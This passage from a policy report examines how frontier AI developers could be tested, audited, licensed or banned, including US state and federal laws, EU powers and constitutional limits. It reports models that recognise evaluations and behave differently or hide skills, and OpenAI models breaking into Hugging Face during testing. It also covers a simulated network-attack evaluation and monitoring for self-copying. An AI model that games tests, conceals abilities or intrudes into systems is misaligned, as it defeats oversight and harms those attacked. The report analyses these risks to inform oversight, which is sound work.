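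Taxpayers fund both bodies, so neither loses income by displeasing a developer. Both can consult government scientists with classified knowledge of weapons, which few private auditors can do. But developers decide whether to give them access, and either government could change its institute's priorities or cut its budget.

In April 2026 the British institute reported on one such test, in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, attempted a simulated attack on a corporate network. The institute estimated that the attack's 32 steps would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly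 have been anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work, and the institute published its evaluation the following week. The results gave outsiders independent support for Anthropic's caution, but the evaluation did not decide the model's release, and the institute could not have stopped a general release.

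The European Commission has more power over models on the EU market. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate such a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. But it cannot use these powers on SSI's unreleased work, which falls under the AI Act's research exemption.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to let the federal government examine some models early. The order told agencies including the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to design a voluntary framework by 1 August, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The government would get access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before their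 wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order would have given the government 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The signed order does not require a licence, permit or clearance for new models.

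The order addresses developers' fear of leaks by referring to "intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. Developers may also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that receive a model early, partly so they can protect critical infrastructure. Federal assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

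Thirty days leaves a company little time to fix problems. If it plans to release a model on 1 September, officials could receive the model on 2 August. A three-week test would leave nine days to fix anything serious, and the government could not make the company delay the release. The 30 days are also counted back from a release date, which SSI may not have for years. A review shortly before release could easily start after an incident like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

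### The September 2026 White House accord

The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September relies on internal and external auditors more than on government testers. It leaves room for later regulation, according to the Associated Press, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

Internal auditors work for the company and usually report to its board instead of to the managers whose work they review. They know the company well and can check it all year, but their careers depend on it. External auditors are freer to report bad news, though they may still hope to keep the client.

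No agency can fine a company merely for ignoring a voluntary accord. The Federal Trade Commission might have a case if a signatory falsely told customers that an outside auditor had approved its safety practices. Such a case would not apply to SSI, which did not sign and has no customers.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with its own safety framework.

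Audits begin on 1 January 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 works out to more than $3 million every half hour.

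Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a way to avoid duplicate audits. The state's emergency agency must list any federal requirements that are at least as strict, and a company could then satisfy the Illinois rule by following the federal one. The Illinois Act also requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This disclosure would show whether a company relied entirely on its own staff.

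Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from asking companies to document their safety work to asking them to show that it operates as intended. It compares the law with the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires audits of very large online platforms. But the Illinois audit measures a company against promises the company wrote in its own framework. If the company promised a hacking test "where appropriate", an auditor can hardly report a breach when managers decide that no test was appropriate. An auditor could check a promise to run the test after every fourfold increase in training computation.

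### Voluntary verification in California

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors that differ in effect from SB 315. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) after they demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks.

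GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly states that no developer has to hire an IVO. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, but the Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the application rules. An IVO's first yearly report is due no sooner than 12 months after its designation, so if the agency takes until its deadline, the first reports will be due in 2029 at the earliest.

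SB 813 is more detailed than most proposals about who can be trusted to audit. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the IVO must not depend on that company for its operations or management. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity when it decides how to suspend or remove an IVO. Its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

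Developers have one reason to volunteer for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. This could encourage careful companies to pay for a demanding audit, but it could also attract companies that mainly want a certificate to show a judge, so the agency's choice of standards matters.

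### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers

The federal FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit by an outside examiner, according to a summary of the July text by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO for continuous assessment. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

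An IVO would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, which is harder than judging whether the company kept its promises. The July text treats precautions as adequate if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion in benefits and has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. The company's customers might receive most of the benefits while other people bore the losses. The Under Secretary who licenses IVOs could reduce this problem by setting a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, if courts agreed that the bill allowed it.

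Trahan's November revision, as Lau and colleagues describe it, includes audits of recursive self-improvement. Auditors could use them to check how much AI-written code reached a training run without human review. Whether the audits applied to SSI would depend on the final bill's revenue tests. Under the July thresholds, SSI might need a yearly audit if interest counts as revenue, but it would not face continuous assessment because its sales are below $5 billion.

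| Evaluator | Who pays | Who selects | Access | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Federal taxpayers | The agency chooses its testers | What the developer agrees to provide | Developer and federal officials; the public sees some reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The institute chooses its testers | What the developer agrees to provide | Developer and British officials; the public sees some reports |
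| SB 315 auditor | Developer | Developer | Records for checking compliance | Two state bodies; the public gets a summary and a redacted report |
| SB 813 IVO | Normally the client | Client, from a state list | Set by contract | Mainly the client; the state receives yearly reports on methods |
| FRONTIER auditor, July text | Developer | Developer | Records for checking compliance | Federal officials and participating states; the public gets a redacted report |
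| FRONTIER IVO, July text | Developer | Developer, from a federal list | Unredacted records at any time | Commerce rules would decide; imminent risks go to the secretary |

### Evaluators embedded in companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a laboratory for months or years, with nearly the same access as an employee. The evaluator can follow a training run as it happens and notice when managers change a safety rule. The three outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach had only six days at OpenAI.

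American nuclear regulators use a public version of this arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and they can walk through the plant at any hour. The commission limits how long they stay at one site so they don't become too close to the plant's staff. Plant owners pay fees to the commission, but the commission hires the inspectors and receives their reports.

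An AI company that voluntarily hires an outside evaluator can end the contract after an unwelcome report. Officials should ask who can remove the evaluator, which meetings and computer systems the evaluator can't access, and whether the evaluator can contact a regulator without the company's permission. An agreement that lets the company approve every publication gives the public little assurance, though managers may still learn something useful from the evaluation.

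### Projects with unfinished models or only a plan

Testing SSI would be difficult even if the company cooperated. A model partway through training may fail a task it could perform a month later. Developers also improve finished models with further training, software tools and more time to work on each answer, so an early test usually understates what a model will be able to do. If SSI's model keeps changing its weights during use, as rumoured, each result applies only to the version tested.

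Evaluators can catch some changes in a model's abilities by testing it at intervals during training. In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised tests after every fourfold increase in effective training computation. For a run first tested at 10^25 FLOP and ending at 5 × 10^26, that rule would mean further tests at 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26, plus one at the end. A new training method could produce a sudden gain between scheduled tests, so the laboratory would also need a rule for unscheduled tests when a model improves unexpectedly.

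An auditor can examine a company even when it has only a research plan and no capabilities to test. Security is a good place to start because a new laboratory already has research worth stealing. The auditor can ask specialists to try to copy a dummy file of model weights and see whether anyone notices.

Stopping rules are easier to audit when they name an event, such as the model copying itself to another computer. A rule to stop "if the risk becomes unacceptable" leaves the decision to the person in charge. An auditor can also hold an unannounced drill, asking staff to halt a run and measuring how long they take. The audit should also cover who watches overnight runs and whether the person who can stop a run earns a bonus for finishing it.

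An auditor can use experiment records to detect work that the company left out of its account. Suppose a laboratory rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, but its records cover only 5.4 million. On the assumptions used earlier to estimate SSI's computing, the missing 1.8 million chip-hours could supply about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Broken or idle machines might explain the gap, but the auditor would know to ask about it.

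Before a large training run begins, the auditor can also have researchers write down what they expect the model to be able to do, then compare their predictions with the results. Repeated large errors would suggest that the company cannot foresee its own models' abilities. These checks can show whether a company is ready to notice danger and act on it, but they cannot establish that a future superintelligence would be safe.

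### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor who displeases a client may lose next year's contract. SB 315 forbids auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, such as shares, and SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but auditors under either rule may still hope to be rehired. For example, an auditor paid $5 million a year who expects to keep the client for ten years risks losing $50 million by being strict.

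There is good experimental evidence that changing who selects and pays auditors can help. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

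An AI regulator could copy much of that design by charging developers a fee, assigning auditors at random from a licensed list and repeating a sample of the auditors' tests. Random assignment would work less well if only two firms could audit a frontier laboratory. Judgements about catastrophic risk are also harder to check than chimney emissions readings, so repeating tests would catch false measurements more reliably than bad judgements.

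The FRONTIER Act relies more on licensing. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed. Competition could also reward leniency, because developers choose which verifier to hire. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the rules that the Under Secretary would have to write, including those on verifiers' conflicts of interest, funding and loss of licence. It points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on verifiers' independence, but its report might come too late to correct a weak audit.

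### Models that behave differently in tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. AI evaluators have a similar problem because models can learn to recognise the signs of a test from their training data, even if the developer did not intend it.

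In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to tell test conversations from real use. The best scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those models are now old, and a model that recognises a test may not behave differently. But when Anthropic suppressed signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence if the evaluator cannot tell whether the model recognised the test.

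The best remedies need deep access. An evaluator can build tests from real work, inspect a model's internal activity and read logs of how staff normally use it. If evaluators suspect that a model is hiding a skill, they can train it a little more on the task and see whether its score rises sharply. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that models get harder to oversee as they grow more powerful and that it is becoming harder to understand why they act as they do. SSI's research logs may be the only record of ordinary use of its models, which would make them more valuable to an evaluator than another set of prepared questions.

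### Too few qualified evaluators

A good evaluation of a frontier model may need a machine-learning engineer, a hacker, a biologist and someone who can audit a company. Laboratories compete for the same people and can offer them shares. The EU code of practice already allows for a shortage of evaluators by letting signatories do without an outside evaluator if they search properly and cannot find a qualified one.

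The shortage of assessors could harm competition as well as safety. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, warns that if only a handful of organisations could assess a model, new laboratories might run out of money while waiting. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would reduce that danger by requiring continuous assessment only from very large developers. It would also let an IVO subcontract specialised work, but a verifier that subcontracts most of the testing must still know enough to recognise a bad result.

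Policymakers and companies disagree about where to build the missing expertise. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. According to amuse on X, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review and considers third-party audits alone inadequate. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for a stronger CAISI within a federal system that would replace state laws. OpenAI's support may help such a law pass, but Congress should not let the company decide which tests CAISI runs on OpenAI's models.

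A system that combined government and private auditors would make the best use of the people available. CAISI could employ the few specialists who need classified information and could write shared tests, while licensed private auditors checked security, records and stopping rules. Congress could fund fellowships and allow higher government pay for evaluators, who would have to wait before joining a laboratory they had tested. Illinois has given the market until 2028 to prepare. If a state agency started trial audits in 2027, it would learn before the deadline how many firms can do the work.

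## Licensing or banning development

An outside evaluator may find that a model is dangerous but have no power to stop the company from using it. Licensing gives an agency that power by requiring the company to get permission before it acts, while a ban means that nobody can give permission.

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a licence to train a general-purpose model. China comes closest. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. Those rules exempt research that a company keeps to itself, so a laboratory that operated like SSI would not need approval in China either.

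### What the licence covers

Legislators first have to choose which activity needs permission.

| Licensed activity | When the company applies | What the agency can control | Effect on SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the company | Before large-scale work begins | Security, management, ownership | Covered from the start |
| A training run | Before each run above a threshold | Size, location, tests during the run | Covered for each large run |
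| Internal use | Before staff put a trained model to work | Network access, number of copies, use in AI research | Covered without a release |
| Release | Before outsiders get access | Safeguards, monitoring of customers | Perhaps not covered for years |

Banks need a charter before they take deposits, and examiners can visit them at any time afterwards. A similar licence would let an agency examine SSI long before it had a product. But a company can change its plans completely while its licence lasts. Licensing each training run instead would tie permission to a definite plan, but it depends on a compute threshold and on runs having a clear end, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

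Internal use is the hardest activity to license because it includes so much ordinary work. A licence for it should therefore cover only the few high-risk uses suggested earlier, such as unsupervised access to the internet. A release licence is much easier to enforce, but it comes too late to prevent accidents during testing.

The best combination for a speculative project is probably a company licence for routine work, with separate permission for the riskiest internal uses and for any training run larger than any the company has completed.

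### Evidence and deadlines

An applicant cannot test a model it has not trained. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem when a company wants to test a new drug on people for the first time. The company submits animal results, manufacturing details and a trial plan, but does not yet have to show that the drug works. It may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. An AI agency could likewise ask for results from smaller models, a prediction of the new model's abilities, proof that the weights are secure and a written rule for stopping. Smaller models may be a poor guide, however, if a new method produces sudden gains.

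The law also has to set a standard for approval. The FRONTIER Act's standard, described in *The Frontier Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, balances benefits against catastrophic risk. A licensing agency that borrowed this standard would have trouble applying it to a company that has no model, because the founders could claim almost any benefit for a future superintelligence. The agency would find it easier to judge the company's controls, such as whether staff can shut down every copy of a model within an hour.

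Congress must decide what happens to an application if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval would let dangerous training runs through whenever the agency was short of staff, but automatic refusal would let the agency halt an industry without giving a reason. One compromise is to automatically approve only runs no larger than those the company has already completed safely. Larger runs would need an express decision, which a court could order the agency to make.

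The choice of agency affects how much the president can influence a decision. The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will. A commission with members from both parties depends less on one person, though since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. In either case, technical staff could publish their recommendation so that the public would know when a political appointee had overruled them.

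### An application by a company without a product

The California company in the earlier example has $7 billion, no revenue and a plan for a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In this invented case, it already holds a company licence and has rented 40,000 chips. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, the run will last 145 days, from 1 August to 24 December.

- **1 March.** The company applies. It names the person who can halt the run and predicts that the finished model will succeed in two of ten simulated attacks on a corporate network.
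- **11 March.** The agency confirms that the file is complete, which starts a 90-day deadline.
- **April.** An evaluator chosen by the agency copies a dummy file of weights without anyone noticing. The company repairs the weakness, and a second attempt fails.
- **9 June.** The agency approves the run on three conditions. The company may not exceed 2 × 10^26 FLOP or connect the model to the internet, and it must test the model at 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the model does much better than predicted, the run stops for up to 14 days.
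- **30 August.** At the first test, the model succeeds in eight attacks out of ten, and the company stops the run.

At October's average H100 rental price, the idle chips cost about $2.6 million a day. A full 14-day pause would cost $37 million, almost a tenth of the run's expected cost of $381 million. The company therefore has a reason to predict high scores next time, so that the model's results don't surprise the agency. The agency can counter this by attaching stricter conditions to any run with alarming predictions.

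After the pause, the agency lowers the limit to 10^26 FLOP. The company may ask for the original limit back if it improves its security. It may also appeal, first to officials who took no part in the decision and then to a federal court. The lower limit should apply during the appeal, because a judge cannot undo training, but the appeal must be quick, since a small company could run out of money while it waits. If the agency suspended or revoked the licence, it would need to hold a hearing within a couple of weeks.

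When training ends, the company wants the model to help design a successor. It needs a new permission for this, and the agency can now test the finished model. The agency might allow 100 copies to run on a closed network, with staff reviewing all the code the copies write. The company has still released nothing, so it would never have had to apply if only release required a licence.

### The licensing debate since 2023

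The idea gained prominence in Congress on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM favoured rules for particular uses of AI over a new agency. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a short framework that September. It called for an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or high-risk systems such as facial recognition.

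More detailed plans followed in 2024. In *RTFB*, thezvi reviewed a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The bill proposed emergency powers and a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration that would issue permits and monitor hardware. A bill before the U.S. Congress that year would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing. Neither proposal became law. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

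*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some Trump administration officials compared their own oversight plans to an "FDA for AI", but that both the May 2026 draft and the order Trump signed in June ruled this out. Nothing in the order may "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) repeats a claim by an Axios source that David Sacks secured this wording with Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official. If so, he probably did it before the calls that postponed the May signing, since the draft already contained the wording.

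The clause prevents agencies from treating the order as a source of licensing power. Congress could still create a licence, and a later president could revoke the clause. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls the clause an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing, which suggests a broader legal effect than it has.

The administration has promoted the same position abroad. In September 2026, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating new AI regulators, Forkast reports. The principles favour applying each sector's existing rules, which would do little to regulate SSI because it doesn't yet work in any regulated sector.

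### S. 2938 and the Energy Department's tests

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, S. 2938, would postpone the decision on licensing. The U.S. Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Every covered developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over source code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not release a covered model and would face daily fines.

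Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the bill would "condition deployment on compliance". This is weaker than a licence because developers comply just by taking part and supplying what the secretary asks for. The bill sets no passing score and does not let the secretary refuse a release. If a model helped testers plan a weapon in every attempt, the department would report the danger and recommend precautions, but the developer could still release the model without breaking this law.

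The bill gives developers even more freedom over internal use. A developer's duty to take part doesn't depend on a release, so the department could obtain SSI's weights and test the model while staff were using it, but could not restrict their use. Even after disastrous test results, SSI could let the model design its successor or access the internet. Lending the model to an outside evaluator might count as deployment, because the model would leave the company's custody.

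The bill also sets no deadline for the department to finish a test, and it gives developers no special route of appeal or protection for trade secrets. The restriction on release would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the programme might not exist for another three months. Companies already selling covered models would need to know whether they could continue in the meantime. Congress could solve this by delaying the restriction until the programme opens.

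Under the bill, the secretary must send Congress a plan within 360 days that recommends licensing requirements, certification procedures and ways to monitor chips and cloud computing. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop superintelligence, supports this approach. MIRI's governance team argues in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the tests would give the government awareness it badly needs.

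LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee in September 2025. Other members can still reuse the text. A draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a title whose headings on the duty to participate and the evaluation programme match those in S. 2938.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and require permission for advanced AI that falls short of it. A temporary pause on systems at or above 10^25 FLOP would come first. It would stop developers from training these systems or deploying any they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

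Stan reports that the pause would begin at once. Its length would depend partly on the president and the Senate, because it would end only when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until 2013. A president who opposed the AI law could prolong the pause by not nominating anyone, or try to end it early by declaring a tiny department fully staffed. Setting a minimum staff size and a deadline for the rules would limit both tactics.

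SSI could still do a lot of research during the pause. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, would cost about $12.5 million at $2 a chip-hour. The $700 million used in the earlier estimate would pay for 56 such runs. If Sutskever is right that progress now depends on new ideas, SSI might make its most important advances in experiments of this size.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department, and each advanced model would need approval before deployment. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure,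 including data centres. These powers would give the government much more control over internal use than S. 2938 would.

The permanent ban matters more to SSI than to most companies, because building superintelligence is its only stated goal. SSI could not obtain a charter without giving up that goal. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the draft also forbids owning or funding superintelligence, as well as systems with its "precursor characteristics". An investor might argue that a bank transfer to SSI only funds research, since no superintelligence exists yet. Prosecutors could respond that the company's own website gives superintelligence as its goal. Congress should settle this point in the bill, because lenders and chip suppliers would otherwise have to guess which payments were legal.

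The bill would also affect work already under way at larger companies. Casar said in the press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as AI developing new AI in place of humans. Sanders and Casar said the department would supervise the removal of some capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying a system means deleting every copy of its weights, which inspectors can confirm only if they know where all the copies are.

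The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Its supporters hope to have a better chance in 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants Democrats to take up the pause and the ban on the first day of the new Congress, though Wilkins notes that moderates in the party may not agree.

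### The precedent of fusion machines

American regulators have already written rules for nuclear fusion, a technology nobody could yet sell. In April 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided how to license fusion machines, which would generate power by joining atomic nuclei. At the time no company had a commercial fusion plant, and several that investors favoured had never produced electricity.

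The commission's staff had considered regulating fusion machines like nuclear reactors, under the lighter rules for radioactive materials, or under a combination of the two. The staff preferred the combination, but the commissioners chose the materials rules, which already covered hospitals and particle accelerators. They reasoned that the designs expected soon posed much less danger than reactors, and told staff to come back if a future design presented a substantially greater hazard. Congress wrote the approach into law in 2024.

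Under these rules, an applicant must explain what radioactive material it will hold, how it will shield workers and who is trained to handle an accident. It doesn't have to show that fusion will be profitable. Most states can issue the licences themselves under agreements with the commission. Washington State's health department, for example, licensed Polaris, a test machine built by the start-up Helion.

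An AI agency could likewise regulate the hazards of the present experiment, leave investors to judge whether it will work, and reconsider the rules when designs change. But fusion engineers can measure tritium, a radioactive fuel, and calculate how much radiation would escape in an accident. A fusion reaction also stops when the machine fails. Nobody can make an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so the fusion rules are a better model for licensing a laboratory's security and early experiments than for deciding whether its final goal is safe.

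### Arguments for and against a licence

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make released models reliably safe, and that models can spread quickly once people have copies. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences to deploy or even develop frontier models. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover.

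The break-ins of 2026 later supported part of their case, because the laboratories learned what their models could do only after outsiders had been harmed. Some employees now want stricter limits than a licence. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who considers "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of current development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four, according to the Associated Press. These are opinions rather than measurements, but a regulator would probably not let a chemical company begin work that its own chief executive described this way.

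Neel Guha and colleagues set out the main objections to licensing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law review essay first circulated in 2023. They describe a "regulatory mismatch", in which a rule does not fit the harm it is meant to prevent. For instance, requiring a licence to train large models would do little about discrimination by a small hiring program. They also doubt that government has the expertise to judge applications, and warn that licensing could protect established companies from competitors.

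Their first objection is weaker against a law aimed only at catastrophic risks from large laboratories. A training licence is quite well suited to addressing accidents during training, but less suited to addressing harm from published weights, because the agency loses control of the weights once people download them.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* that a drug is a fixed product that researchers can test in trials, whereas an AI model is hard to define as a single product, and nobody can list all the ways it might cause harm. They expected regulators to learn from less demanding rules and better tests first. That is a reasonable argument for starting with company licences and reports, but it is less reassuring for a project that hopes to move from secret research to superintelligence without an intermediate product.

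Licensing can protect incumbents from competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, admitted no new major carriers between 1938 and 1978. The cost of applying can also exclude small companies. A $10 million application would add about 7 per cent to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run priced at $139 million, but it would cost about seven times as much as a run using the efficient method described earlier, which needed only $1.4 million of computing. A legislature can reduce these problems by charging fees in proportion to spending and forbidding the agency to consider whether the market needs another company. The law required the airline board to consider this.

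Expertise is harder to provide, and critics of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also fear political favouritism. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* doubts federal competence because the Postal Service and Amtrak lose money, though it accepts that these losses do not prove an AI regulator would fail. Its warning about politicisation is more serious, because a cabinet secretary could delay a rival's model while approving an ally's. Publishing the reasons for decisions and hearing appeals quickly would reduce this risk. A waiting period before officials could work for an applicant, like the one suggested for evaluators, would also help, but it would make specialists harder to recruit.

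Supporters of a complete ban think licensing offers too little protection, because no applicant could convincingly show that a superintelligence would remain under control. Opponents answer that a permanent ban would prevent cures and discoveries, and that safety methods may improve. A law could meet both concerns by prohibiting superintelligence until Congress votes to allow it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the danger but argued that "a more measured approach" was necessary, Roll Call reports.

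### Free speech and delegated power

A developer that was refused a licence would probably claim that the government had violated the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films because it lacked safeguards such as a quick decision and prompt review by a judge.

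Computer code can be speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program online. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. A ban on publishing model weights would face a similar challenge. The free-speech argument is weaker against restrictions on training a secret model on 40,000 chips, because the government would be regulating a physical activity and the company would not be addressing anyone.

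The Supreme Court also gave weight to national security in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. A licensing statute would be most likely to survive a legal challenge if it listed concrete dangers, such as hacking or weapons design, and barred officials from considering the political content of a model's output.

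The second constitutional question is how much Congress can leave to an agency. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which courts have usually interpreted generously. The Supreme Court did so again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), upholding a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic importance. The Commerce Department therefore could not safely build a licensing system on an old statute about trade or defence.

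S. 2938 avoids much of this difficulty by requiring Congress to approve any new definition of an advanced system. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the secretary could adjust the compute threshold without Congress's approval, and breaking some of the rules would be a crime. The Supreme Court upheld a similar power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), which let the attorney general temporarily ban drugs under a law that set out specific factors for him to consider. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a court rather than the new department might ultimately decide what counts as superintelligence.

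### Whether projects would move abroad

SSI has an office in Tel Aviv and could try to move its research there if the United States refused it a licence. Other companies could train models wherever electricity was cheap. Opponents of a pause also say that Chinese laboratories would continue while American ones waited. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

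A company that moved abroad to avoid an American licensing law could relocate its staff more easily than its computing. A training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 40,000 H100 chips would need about 56 megawatts, roughly what 45,000 American homes use, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the server and cooling. The company would also need advanced chips, most of which depend on designs from the United States, factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. The American government could block exports of these chips to the company.

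The advantage is smaller for smaller runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the pause threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, would need only 2,000 of the same chips, running for 145 days on less than 3 megawatts. Smugglers have already taken restricted Nvidia chips into China, as Jensen Huang conceded to the Senate. Chip controls can therefore delay a large project more reliably than they can stop a small and efficient one.

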